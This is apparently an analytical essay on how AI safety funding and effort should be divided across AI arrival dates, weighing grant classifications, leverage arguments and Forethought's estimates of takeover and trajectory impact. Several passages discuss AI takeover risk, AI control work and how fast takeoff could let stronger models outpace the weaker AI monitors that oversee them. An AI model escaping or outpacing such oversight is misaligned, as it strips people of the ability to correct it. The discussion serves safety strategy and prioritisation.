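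Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about when they expect their own work to become useful. The closest substitute is a survey of people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in the field. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median estimate was 2033 for the year by which AI has an even chance of being able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Only 22 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of this by 2030. The definition includes manual jobs, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work.

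Respondents' timelines did affect their priorities for the field. Those with medians of 2032 or earlier leaned towards more effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later medians leaned towards much less. If the field's leaders moved their medians from 2030 to 2035, its funding might therefore shift too. But the summit's organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

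### Sorting grants by date

Anyone who set out to count short-timeline grants would have to decide what makes a grant one. There are at least three reasonable rules:

- **Funder's belief:** the funder made the grant because it thinks transformative AI may arrive soon.
- **Grantee's aim:** the people doing the work say that it is meant for early arrival.
- **Date of payoff:** most of the work will have its effect before 2029.

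The rules give conflicting results even for a handful of projects. Coefficient Giving describes five in its account of this year's expansion. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research on a large scale. Redwood's $70 million will let it expand its work, which includes AI control. Epoch AI, which collects public data on AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years and is roughly tripling its capacity. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got an initial $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has not announced a budget for the fifth, Project Tailwind.

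| Project | Size | Funder's belief | Grantee's aim | Date of payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | short | no date | later |
| Redwood Research | $70m | short | short | short |
| Epoch AI | $68m | short | no date | short |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10m | short | no date | later |
| Project Tailwind | not stated | short | no date | later |
| **Short-timeline share of projects** | | **100%** | **20%** | **40%** |
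| **Short-timeline share of the $308m** | | **100%** | **23%** | **45%** |

All five count as short-timeline when classified by the funder's beliefs, because Coefficient Giving's first reason for giving more, and giving it faster, is that advanced AI could arrive soon. A stricter reading of the same rule would count none of them, because Coefficient Giving does not credit any of the five to its short-timelines team, and its other AI teams hedge on timelines.

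Judged by the grantee's aim, only Redwood's project counts as short-timeline work. Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, has said publicly that most people should focus on short timelines, though this may not be the organisation's official position. Coefficient Giving's descriptions of the other four projects don't mention when advanced AI might arrive.

The payoff column depends on guesses about when each project will produce most of its value. Redwood and Epoch already have staff and publish regularly, so most of the work this money funds should be out before 2029, although the last part of Epoch's grant may run past then. The other three have to recruit first. If Resolution produced most of its value by the end of 2028, the short-timeline share of the money would rise from 45 to 97 per cent. Grants this large can change any such count substantially. Resolution alone could account for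 up to 16 per cent of what Coefficient Giving commits to AI this year.

Fast grantmaking also doesn't mean that the funded work will produce results quickly. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation with him, but few mathematicians will move into AI safety and produce important results within two years.

Coefficient Giving chose to publicise these five projects as examples, so their shares can't be used to estimate those of the whole field. But the same grants can look like a complete commitment to short timelines or like a hedge, depending on the rule used to classify them.

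All three rules also force each project into one category, and much of the work does not fit in just one. Epoch's data would help people planning for 2028 as well as people planning for 2040. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* notes that research meant for early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI arrives late. If a grant counted as short-timeline only when it would be wasted if AI arrived late, few of the five would qualify, and perhaps none.

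### Two opposite impressions

Without a count of the field's work, people have relied on their own impressions. Ord sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. This is weak evidence about where effort goes, because people call for work they think is missing. Ord would probably see just as many calls if the field were doing too little work on short timelines.

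The commenter who disputed his description had earlier written an essay called *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*. Non-alignment problems are those that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers intended, such as AI-enabled coups or the moral status of digital minds. The commenter reported having seen "approximately zero" research reports on how anyone would solve these problems on short timelines, and offered this as support for the complaint that such research tacitly assumes advanced AI will arrive late.

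The commenter thinks the best answer is to pause AI development. On this view, a field hedging properly against early arrival would put much more effort into delaying AI, because the sooner it arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. The commenter concedes that each option's feasibility also matters. A pause would need governments or companies to act within the same few years, and persuading them might take as long as the research.

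Dickens makes a similar complaint about the whole field. He thinks much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, but by his reading, forecasts give it a 25 to 75 per cent chance of arriving within five to ten years. He argues that research reduces risk only once a government or an AI company adopts the results. Ideally, he says, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years developing a field of AI policy, reach a consensus and then campaign for it, but by then it would probably be too late. He wants more people to brief politicians, draft laws and organise peaceful public action, and he estimates that this work gets less than a tenth as much money as research.

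The available headcounts support part of Dickens's case. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. The 2025 list of organisations has roughly 160 people in non-technical research and 80 in advocacy, a ratio of about two to one. It counts another 220 under governance, some of whom also do research. At the February summit, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy as areas needing significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

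This doesn't show that research is slow. Safety researchers at an AI company can sometimes get a result into use within months, while a campaign for a new law can take a decade. Dickens spent three months on his review and had no background in policy. He believes that a moratorium on the most advanced AI would be the best outcome, which gave him reason to see advocacy as urgent. He also wrote before Coefficient Giving expanded this year.

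Ord's impression and the commenter's could both be right. Ord's evidence is about what people ask for, which is close to the grantee's aim. The commenter and Dickens apply a strict version of the date-of-payoff test, asking whether the work would be finished and adopted in time to have any effect. Many researchers may sincerely be trying to help in short-timeline worlds with projects that would finish too late to help there. If so, the field's stated aims would be heavily concentrated on short timelines, but its work would leave it poorly prepared for them. A funder who cares about results should give more weight to the work's effects than to its aims.

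### How large the short-timeline share could be

The field is preparing for advanced AI to arrive early, but it has not committed all its resources to the next two years. Coefficient Giving has a team that focuses on early arrival, and in the few types of technical work whose timing is fairly clear, far more people work on present and near-future systems than on theory that needs many years. The field is also training thousands of newcomers and founding organisations that will still be growing in 2028.

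The share of the field's work that counts as short-timeline work would probably be small if a funder included only work meant exclusively for early arrival, at least for Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, but it might be most of the field if the funder included everything that could help before 2029. The evidence does not support a more precise estimate. In the invented example used earlier, 60 per cent was the best share and 90 per cent was far too much. Nobody outside the funders can say which figure is closer to the actual share, and the funders may not know either.

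A better way to count would be to ask the people running each project how much of its full effect they would expect if transformative AI arrived in 2028, 2033 or 2045, rather than put each project in a single category. Epoch might give similar answers for all three dates, while Tsimerman might give a low one for 2028 and high ones for the other two. The answers would be rough, and applicants might skew them towards what they thought the funder believed, so someone else should estimate a sample independently. Coefficient Giving could start with its largest grants. It has made most of its grants over $20 million for AI and biosecurity this year, so a few dozen sets of answers might cover a large part of the money.

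## Why work aimed at early arrival might achieve more

A field can sensibly give most of its effort to worlds it considers unlikely if effort achieves enough more in those worlds to make up for their low probability. Greenblatt made this case in his March 2026 reply to Ord. He agreed that everyone's probabilities should cover a wide range of dates and that plans should allow for this, but he still thought that most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on short timelines.

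He argues partly that work aimed at early dates is neglected and that it carries over well to later ones. His other reasons are about leverage. Less will have changed by an early date, so work is easier to target. Early worlds are also riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work have more leverage where the risk is higher. Finally, he expects people to think better about nearby problems.

How much more leverage there must be in short-timeline worlds for Greenblatt to be right depends on how likely those worlds are. His own forecast implies a probability of about 28 per cent. If each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount of good, as in the earlier invented example, those worlds should get more than half of the field's effort once leverage there is more than 72 ÷ 28, or about 2.6, times what it is elsewhere. On Ord's 10 per cent, it would have to be more than nine times as high. But Greenblatt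 did not say how soon AI must arrive for a timeline to count as short. If he meant anything within five years, his forecast gives those worlds a 50 per cent chance, and a slight advantage in leverage would be enough.

### Known companies, methods and governments

Someone planning for 2028 can make a good guess at who will build transformative AI and how. Delaney counts this predictability among the reasons to act on shorter timelines. If AI arrives much later, perhaps after a long slump and by some method other than today's language models, he thinks it is less clear what to do about it now. The balance of power between countries is also harder to predict that far ahead. Ord similarly would expect the same American president, leading companies and main technologies if transformative AI came in 2028.

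If advanced AI arrives soon, safety researchers can test a safeguard on models that resemble the ones it will have to work on. Today's leading models reason in written human language before they answer, and Ord told Wiblin that this is a great and unexpected advantage for safety because people can read the reasoning. A team could build a monitor that searches this reasoning for signs of deception and have it in use well before 2029. It would be of little use in 2035 if developers had switched to models whose reasoning nobody can read.

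Plans with several such requirements go out of date quickly. Suppose a plan works only while a particular company leads and a particular training method dominates, and each condition has, say, a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year. The chance that both still hold is 66 per cent (0.9⁴) after two years and 15 per cent (0.9¹⁸) after nine.

People in AI safety also have unusual access to the companies now leading AI development. Many work there or collaborate with people who do, and Forethought expects new safety methods to have a better chance of adoption while this access lasts. A government project would probably be harder to influence, even after years of building political connections, and a Chinese project harder still.

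All this supports Greenblatt, but only as long as today's companies stay in front. Ord suggests they could lose their lead if a financial crash ruins those that have spent the most, or if export controls push China to build a better chip industry of its own. He told Wiblin that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to displace the companies. If another developer overtakes them, knowing how they make decisions will be much less useful. Ord also worries that people in AI safety will compromise their principles to please these companies, which would still hurt them if somebody else built the decisive system.

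The difficulty of predicting 2037 is a good reason not to plan for it in detail, but a much weaker reason to neglect general preparation. A funder can train researchers or build institutions without knowing which company will lead.

Knowing who is in charge may not help if they won't listen. In a short-timeline world, the present American administration will almost certainly still be in office when transformative AI arrives. Delaney points out that if this administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation, political work has better prospects on longer timelines. Ord thinks public opinion could be very different by 2035, when increasingly capable AI may have pushed unemployment above 10 per cent and slowing AI down could win votes.

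An unreceptive government mostly weakens the case for lobbying in Washington before 2029. Greenblatt's point about familiar targets is therefore strongest for technical work and policy inside companies, and weaker for work that depends on legislation.

### Thinking about problems close at hand

Greenblatt's remaining practical reason is that planning for an early date makes it easier to stay in "near mode". People in near mode think about particular people, tasks and obstacles, as they would when planning next week's work. In the opposite state, they think in abstractions and are more easily satisfied with a plan that merely sounds good. Greenblatt expects near mode to protect people from some of these biases, though he gave no evidence for this.

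He is probably right that it helps to have a date close enough to check against. A researcher who expects to put a safeguard into a company's systems next spring will soon learn whether the engineers there will accept it, while one who writes a strategy for the 2040s may never find out what was wrong with it. Ord also told Wiblin that work for short timelines has the advantage of being more concrete.

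A project can involve concrete tasks now and still do most of its good years later. The founder of a research institute has to hire a director and find an office this year, even if the institute does its most valuable work in 2036. A close deadline can also distort people's judgement. Ord thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. A five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value to the risk of obsolescence and still be the better choice, if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

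Some practical ideas also take a long time to find. Ord's example comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets but each needed proof that the other had done so. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. The idea is concrete, but Ord doubts that people would have reached it without long thought beforehand. He thinks many people who now dismiss the idea of verifying an agreement on AI have spent less than a day on the question.

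This reason of Greenblatt's should influence how a funder divides a budget less than any of his others. The benefit comes mostly from choosing well-defined tasks, which exist for every arrival date.

### More danger in early worlds

Greenblatt did not explain why he thinks short timelines are riskier, but Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher chance of AI takeover if AI research is automated early. Fewer people will have worked on preventing a takeover, and they will have had fewer years of scientific progress to draw on. Takeoff is also likely to be faster. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, improving chip designs or expanding chip production. Software is likely to be the first of these that AI can automate, and improvements to it take effect soonest, while new factories take much longer. If AI is hard to improve, takeoff would start later and proceed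 more slowly, so an early takeoff is more likely to be fast.

A fast takeoff is dangerous partly because many of the most promising methods for controlling powerful AI use weaker, already trusted AI systems to train and monitor stronger ones. If the stronger systems improve too quickly, the weaker ones can no longer keep up, and people have less time to notice problems and respond.

One good argument in the other direction is that if AI arrives early, it will most likely be built on language models, which may be an unusually safe kind of AI. Today's models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, so they acquire a detailed understanding of what people value. A system that learned everything by trying to win strategy games would probably be harder to align. Forethought takes this argument seriously but still thinks takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines. It does not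 estimate the risk at each date.

To illustrate how much a difference in risk can matter, suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 per cent to the three kinds of world, and puts the chance of AI takeover in them at 40, 15 and 5 per cent respectively.

| World | Chance of arrival then | Chance of takeover if so | Chance of both | Share of all takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
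| Short-timeline | 25% | 40% | 10% | 58% |
| Medium-timeline | 35% | 15% | 5.25% | 30% |
| Long-timeline | 40% | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| All | 100% | | 17.25% | 100% |

This forecaster thinks a short-timeline world has only a one in four chance of occurring, but it accounts for more than half of the total risk. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, half of it falls before the 22nd percentile of the forecaster's timelines. Delaney calls this argument "firefighting". He suggests that if the overall risk is quite low, the typical catastrophe might happen at about the 20th percentile of a person's timelines, so people who mainly want to prevent catastrophe should plan for arrival around then.

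The result depends on how steeply the risk falls as timelines lengthen. With takeover risks of 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the shares of the danger would be 35, 37 and 28 per cent, and short-timeline worlds would no longer stand out. The argument is also weaker for anyone who thinks the risk is high in every world, because risk cannot exceed 100 per cent. With risks of 95, 85 and 60 per cent, short-timeline worlds would account for 31 per cent of the danger, not much more than their 25 per cent probability.

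### Where a little more effort helps most

Even if a world accounts for a large share of the danger, people may be able to remove little of it. The world may be so risky that another hundred researchers would almost certainly fail to save it. Greenblatt acknowledged that his view of riskier worlds depends on how high he thinks the risk is and which kinds of work he thinks have the most leverage.

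Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, gave a useful way to think about this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue in which an investor asks a security expert to help a company that makes trading drones. The company's boss has no real interest in security, but the investor hopes that some good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from zero to 10 per cent. The expert replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, advice that makes them five times better leaves them at 200,000 to one against, so the product would still almost certainly be insecure.

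The same fivefold improvement would do much more for a project with a 15 per cent chance of success, raising that chance to about 47 per cent. For a project with a 95 per cent chance, it would add only four points. Extra effort therefore helps most when success is neither very unlikely nor very likely. In a nearly hopeless world it still falls short of what is needed, and in a nearly safe one the problem would probably have been solved anyway.

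Let *s* be the chance of success, and let *x* be the logarithm of the odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). If effort raises *x* at a steady rate, *s* follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort grows, and the gain from a little more effort is the slope of that curve:

d*s*/d*x* = *s*(1 − *s*)

The slope is 0.09 when the chance of success is 10 per cent, 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.09 again at 90 per cent.

In a discussion of Yudkowsky's views, a less pessimistic researcher suggested that a great breakthrough in alignment might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, while the estimate of someone who started at 99 per cent would fall only to 98. The odds improve by a factor of about two in both cases, but the researcher's estimate of the risk falls by ten times as many percentage points.

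The table below applies the formula to three invented forecasters. All three assign probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 per cent to the three kinds of world and expect the risk to fall with time, but they disagree about how high it is. The last column multiplies each slope by the probability of that world and gives the results as shares of their total.

| Forecaster | Takeover risk: short, medium, long | Overall risk | Slope *s*(1 − *s*): short, medium, long | Share of expected gain: short, medium, long |
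|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 40%, 15%, 5% | 17% | 0.24, 0.13, 0.05 | 49%, 36%, 15% |
| Moderate | 70%, 50%, 30% | 47% | 0.21, 0.25, 0.21 | 23%, 39%, 38% |
| Pessimist | 95%, 85%, 60% | 78% | 0.05, 0.13, 0.24 | 8%, 29%, 63% |

The optimist is the forecaster from the previous table, and should still favour early worlds, though by less than the 58 per cent share of the danger implies. For the moderate, the slopes are so similar that risk is hardly a reason to favour any date, and the shares stay close to the arrival probabilities. The pessimist should mostly work on late arrival, because success is achievable there.

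These shares assume that a given amount of work improves the odds by the same factor in every world. Greenblatt's point about familiar targets is one reason the factor might be larger in early worlds, and neglect could be another. Under the earlier assumption about doublings, the optimist should give short-timeline worlds half of all effort if work there improves the log-odds 1.06 times as much as work elsewhere. The moderate would need it to improve them 3.3 times as much, and the pessimist about 12 times. Greenblatt's conclusion is therefore much easier to reach for someone who thinks takeover is fairly unlikely overall than for someone who expects it.

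Uncertainty about how hard alignment is makes the gain from extra effort smaller. Suppose the optimist's 60 per cent chance of success in a short-timeline world is the average of two equally likely cases, an easy one with a 99 per cent chance of success and a hard one with a 21 per cent chance. The average slope is then 0.09 instead of 0.24, because extra effort achieves almost nothing in the easy case. The table's slopes are therefore upper limits. This uncertainty exists for every arrival date, and nobody has shown that it is worse for early ones.

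Delaney calls the pessimist's strategy "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games that Jeffrey Ladish applied to AI risk in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). A *Magic: The Gathering* player who is losing badly should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win the game, and play as if they will draw them. By this reasoning, someone who thinks failure is almost certain if AI arrives before 2029 should hope it arrives later and prepare for that.

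Ladish warned against relying on an unlikely event just because it is comfortable to imagine. A 40 per cent chance of late arrival is not that unlikely, so his warning mostly does not apply to the pessimist in the table. Several people who commented on his post worried instead that nobody knows every way humanity might survive, as a card player knows the deck, and that a person who prepares only for the ways they can think of may damage the other ways. For example, a pessimist could be wrong about early worlds and make them worse by abandoning them.

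A pessimist could also try to delay AI's arrival, as the commenter who disputed Ord's description of the field recommends. A campaign to slow AI down would have to succeed before 2029, so it also counts as work aimed at early arrival. If such a campaign is feasible, the logistic curve may be a reason for a pessimist to switch from alignment research for early arrival to campaigning, rather than to work aimed at later arrival.

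After weighing these and several other considerations, Delaney found the reasons for acting on shorter timelines "a bit stronger". He suggested planning for about the 30th percentile of one's timelines. That percentile falls in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast from January 2026, but in about 2033 on Ord's, which would leave enough time to finish work that takes five years.

### Work on the future after survival

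The arguments so far concern the chance that AI takes control. The objection that Greenblatt found most persuasive concerns work on "better futures", which tries to improve a world in which humans stay in charge, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Greenblatt wrote that his conclusion would be in doubt if the field should devote a large fraction of its work to better futures and if that work had more leverage on longer timelines. He doubted both claims but was very uncertain about them.

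Work on better futures is wasted if AI takes over first, so it is worth more where a takeover is less likely. The hypothetical optimist thinks humans keep control in 60 per cent of short-timeline worlds and 95 per cent of long-timeline ones. All else equal, the same improvement to the future would then be worth about 1.6 times as much in the long-timeline worlds. For the pessimist, whose figures are 5 and 40 per cent, it would be worth eight times as much. The greater danger in early worlds, which some people give as a reason to focus on them, is therefore a reason against focusing on them for work on better futures.

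Forethought notes that today's AI companies are more likely than their successors to listen to people in AI safety about unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems can be conscious. It still tentatively advises people who work on better futures to focus on longer timelines.

Greenblatt's conclusion that most people should focus on short timelines depends partly on how much of the field's effort should go to work on better futures. If that work deserved a fifth of the effort and all of it belonged in later worlds, he could still be right. If it deserved half, he would be wrong even if everyone working to prevent a takeover planned for short timelines.

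## Forethought's estimate of where effort counts most

Work that prevents a takeover and work that improves the world afterwards may do the most good at different dates, so a single estimate of leverage can't settle Greenblatt's doubt about better futures. Taylor and MacAskill of Forethought treat the two separately in a January 2026 research note and put numbers on part of the comparison. They call the note rough and are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

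Forethought's three dates for the full automation of AI research are the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, one for each of the three kinds of world. In the 2027 case, better software drives most of the takeoff, AI improves very quickly, and one company or government may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival can stop it. The safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but doesn't have time to spend most of the money. By 2035 there may have been a slump in AI, or slower but steady progress. Takeoff is probably slowest in the 2045 case, and safety organisations may be able to hire large amounts of human-level AI labour during it.

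### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and *K* the value of the future if there is no takeover. Taylor and MacAskill measure *K* on a scale from 0, the value of a future after a takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. If some project raises these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the expected gain is

*P*₁*K*₁ − *P*₀*K*₀ = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

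The first term on the right is takeover impact, which is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. The second is trajectory impact, which is the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance of getting there. Work on better futures aims at trajectory impact. Many projects do some of both, but Forethought assumes for simplicity that each does only one. It also assumes that nobody can improve the future once AI has taken over.

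Suppose *P* is 0.80 and *K* is 0.27. A project that cuts takeover risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027. A project that raises *K* by 0.01 gains 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.008, about three times as much. MacAskill has used the same reasoning to argue for more work on better futures. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) calls the two factors Surviving and Flourishing and treats work on them as comparable priorities. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably harder to make progress on.

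Most arguments about timelines and leverage cover only how much risk people could remove at each date. Under the formula, preventing a takeover also does more good if the world will go on to do well. If *K* were twice as high in 2035 as in 2027, a researcher would have to remove twice as much risk in the 2027 world to do the same amount of good.

### What a later date changes

Takeoff is probably slower on longer timelines, for the reasons given earlier about software, chips and factories. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning of each problem and more help from AI systems that humans still control. Taylor and MacAskill expect this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to avoid if they saw them coming, such as engineered pandemics. They expect it to help somewhat less with concentration of power, even less with damage to public reasoning, and least with the corruption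 of human values.

People would also understand the problem better, because arrival in 2035 or 2045 allows another eight or eighteen years of work in science, philosophy and institutional design, perhaps with help from AI at about today's level. Wider use of AI could improve government decisions and defences against biological weapons, but it could also spread propaganda and put those weapons within reach of more people. Forethought weakly expects the benefits to outweigh the harms.

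The safety community itself would have more time to grow. Donors can invest money, researchers can train their successors, and each finding can guide the next. Taylor and MacAskill take 10 to 25 per cent a year as the effective altruism movement's past rate of growth and think that it could plausibly continue for another decade or two. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, that compounds to

1.10⁸ ≈ 2.1 times at the low end, and 1.25⁸ ≈ 6.0 times at the high end.

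If each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount of good, as in the earlier invented example, the extra growth is worth between one and about two and a half doublings. Over eighteen years the range widens to 5.6 to 56 times, too wide to be much use in planning.

The evidence for the top of the growth range is a little weak. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the newsletter edition of the note, reports in a footnote that the number of effective altruists grew by 10 to 20 per cent a year between 2015 and 2020. Money committed to the movement rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, but $16.5 billion of that came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. The footnote puts growth without FTX at 24 per cent a year. That figure assumes five years of growth, but 2015 to 2021 is six years, which gives about 20 per cent a year and a multiple of 4.3 by 2035.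 However, AI safety has lately grown much faster than the wider movement, by roughly 40 per cent a year since 2022 according to the headcounts given earlier. That rate is unlikely to last until 2035, and the note also mentions that a movement can die out or lose sight of its values.

A later takeoff could give authoritarian governments more control, which Taylor and MacAskill think would make the future worse. By then, China is more likely to have caught up with or overtaken American AI companies and to make advanced chips at home. Later takeoffs are also more likely to depend on mass-producing chips, and China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly.

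They also think the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous. AI could make engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has built the defences, and great powers may be more tempted to fight before the race to superintelligence is decided. If each such year carries, say, a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, waiting eight more years adds about 4 percentage points of risk, and waiting eighteen adds about 9. Their own estimates of the added risk are smaller because they expect defences to improve as well.

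Finally, the community will probably lose some of its current access to the leading AI projects. Other people will also have put far more effort into preventing AI takeover by then, so each newcomer will be able to achieve less.

### How good a future without takeover would be

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *K* for the three dates. They assume that most of the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best outcome, and that humanity will probably miss it if any one of several things goes wrong over roughly the next century. *K* is then the product of the chances of avoiding each failure. Each row of their table assumes that AI has not taken over and that civilisation has avoided every failure in the rows above.

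| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding a failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
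| **Value of the future, as printed** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |
| **Value of the future, recalculated** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.0436** | **0.0681** | **0.0420** |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if careful reflection would lead from them to the right ones. Reflection fails if people fix their values too early, suppress important true ideas, or fall for ideas that change their values in ways they would not endorse. Aggregation fails if groups with different values can't reach bargains that suit them all, for instance because one group makes threats or because most people vote to ban what a minority values most.

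Forethought left out a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if nothing on the list goes wrong. It had no strong view on how this factor varies with the date, so it used 1 for every date. This does not affect comparisons between dates as long as the factor is constant, but the values themselves may be too high.

The note gives the product of Taylor's four percentages for 2045 as 0.14, but it should be 0.157. Rounding can't explain the gap, since the product would be about 0.152 even if every percentage were at the bottom of its rounding range. By Taylor's figures, the note puts the future at 93 per cent more valuable on 2035 timelines than on 2045 ones, but the table supports only about 75 per cent. The same recalculation raises MacAskill's figure slightly, from 58 to 62 per cent. Both authors' estimates still rank 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 last.

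The advantage of 2035 comes almost entirely from the table's last two rows, which are the hardest to estimate. With only the first two rows, *K* is 4 per cent higher in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 6 per cent higher on MacAskill's. With all four rows, the differences are 31 and 56 per cent. Taylor calls her figures for the last two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about the last one.

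Taylor and MacAskill's agreement about 2045 is also weaker than it looks, because they reach the same order for different reasons. Taylor's estimate falls from 2035 to 2045 mostly because she expects more failures of reflection and aggregation, as she worries that AI-driven propaganda and persuasion will distort people's values. MacAskill's estimated chance of avoiding those failures hardly changes. His estimate falls mainly because he thinks people with good enough values are less likely to have power by 2045. Someone who accepted only the more hopeful figure in each row would see a much smaller decline.

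Taylor and MacAskill disagree most about how good the future would be at any date. MacAskill thinks good enough values may be rare, perhaps held only by people who already have some sympathy for utilitarianism, the view that people should do as much good as possible for everyone. This disagreement mostly cancels out when comparing dates, but it matters a lot when choosing between the two kinds of work. With an 80 per cent chance of avoiding takeover in 2035, raising *K* by 0.01 is worth three times as much as cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on Taylor's figures, and twelve times as much on MacAskill's.

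### When to choose 2027 over 2035

People who work on preventing a takeover can compare the two worlds by dividing their values of *K*. On Taylor's printed figures, the 2035 future is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21, or 1.29, times as much as the 2027 future. On MacAskill's, it is worth 0.068 ÷ 0.044, or 1.54, times as much. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world therefore has more leverage in the 2027 world, and should prefer to work on it, if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.29 points on Taylor's figures or 1.54 points on MacAskill's.

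The rule compares only leverage, so a funder still has to account for how likely each date is. If 2027 and 2035 are typical of short- and medium-timeline worlds, Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast makes medium-timeline worlds 1.7 times as likely as short-timeline ones. To be equally worthwhile, work for 2027 would then have to reduce the risk 2.2 to 2.6 times as much as work for 2035. On Ord's forecast, it would have to be 4.5 to 5.4 times as much.

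Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would clear the 29 to 54 per cent bar. They don't estimate how much risk anyone could remove, so this part of the argument rests on judgement. The three invented forecasters from the discussion of leverage provide a rough check. If the same work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at each date, the optimist expects it to reduce the risk 1.9 times as much in a short-timeline world as in a medium-timeline one, which is well above the bar. The figure is only 0.84 for the moderate and 0.37 for the pessimist. To clear the bar, the work would have to improve the log-odds roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as much in the 2027 world for the moderate, and 3.5 to 4.1 times as much for the pessimist.

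Even the optimist's choice is close once the probability of each world is included. All three forecasters think a medium-timeline world is 1.4 times as likely as a short-timeline one, which raises the bar for choosing 2027 from between 1.29 and 1.54 to between 1.8 and 2.2. The optimist would narrowly choose 2027 on Taylor's figures and 2035 on MacAskill's. Unlike a new doctoral student, an engineer who already works inside a leading AI company has an advantage they may not have in 2035, which could still be a strong reason to choose 2027.

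Funders are in a different position, and Taylor and MacAskill advise those who want to prevent a takeover to plan for AI research to be fully automated closer to 2035. If that happens by the end of 2027, the two expect a shortage of people rather than money, because nobody can start enough projects or train enough researchers to use tens of billions of dollars well in the time left. With a date nearer 2035, funders can increase their spending gradually. A slower takeoff might also give them a long period in which to fund research by AI systems that humans can control. Once one AI system can do a job well, a funder can pay for many copies of it without having to find and train more people.

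This advice suits a very large funder better than a small one. A donor whose $200,000 lets an experienced researcher start work next month is funding the kind of direct work that Forethought recommends for short timelines. Large funders have also committed money faster this year than the note might suggest, though much of it has yet to produce finished work.

The safety community's investments make the funder's problem worse. Shares in today's leading AI companies would probably be worth most if those companies reached transformative AI soon, which is when donors would have the least time to spend the proceeds. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, donors would have more ways to use the money, but a slump or a competitor overtaking these companies could have wiped out much of it. Donors who want to fund work in the 2030s should therefore be wary of keeping all their money in AI companies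 until then.

### Why trajectory work points to later dates

Forethought expects a later takeoff to make avoiding takeover more likely, but can't tell whether it would also increase how much people working on better futures can improve *K*. A later takeoff gives researchers more time to find good ideas. Some important dangers have received in-depth public analysis only in the last few years, including AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government. With another decade or two, researchers might find much better ways to prevent them. But if the community has lost its access to the people building AI by then, nobody may adopt its ideas.

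Taylor and MacAskill see no clear trend in one factor and expect the other to rise, so they tentatively recommend that people doing trajectory work focus on dates such as 2045. The table of *K* estimates how good the future would be by default, not how much anyone could improve it, so it is not evidence for or against this recommendation.

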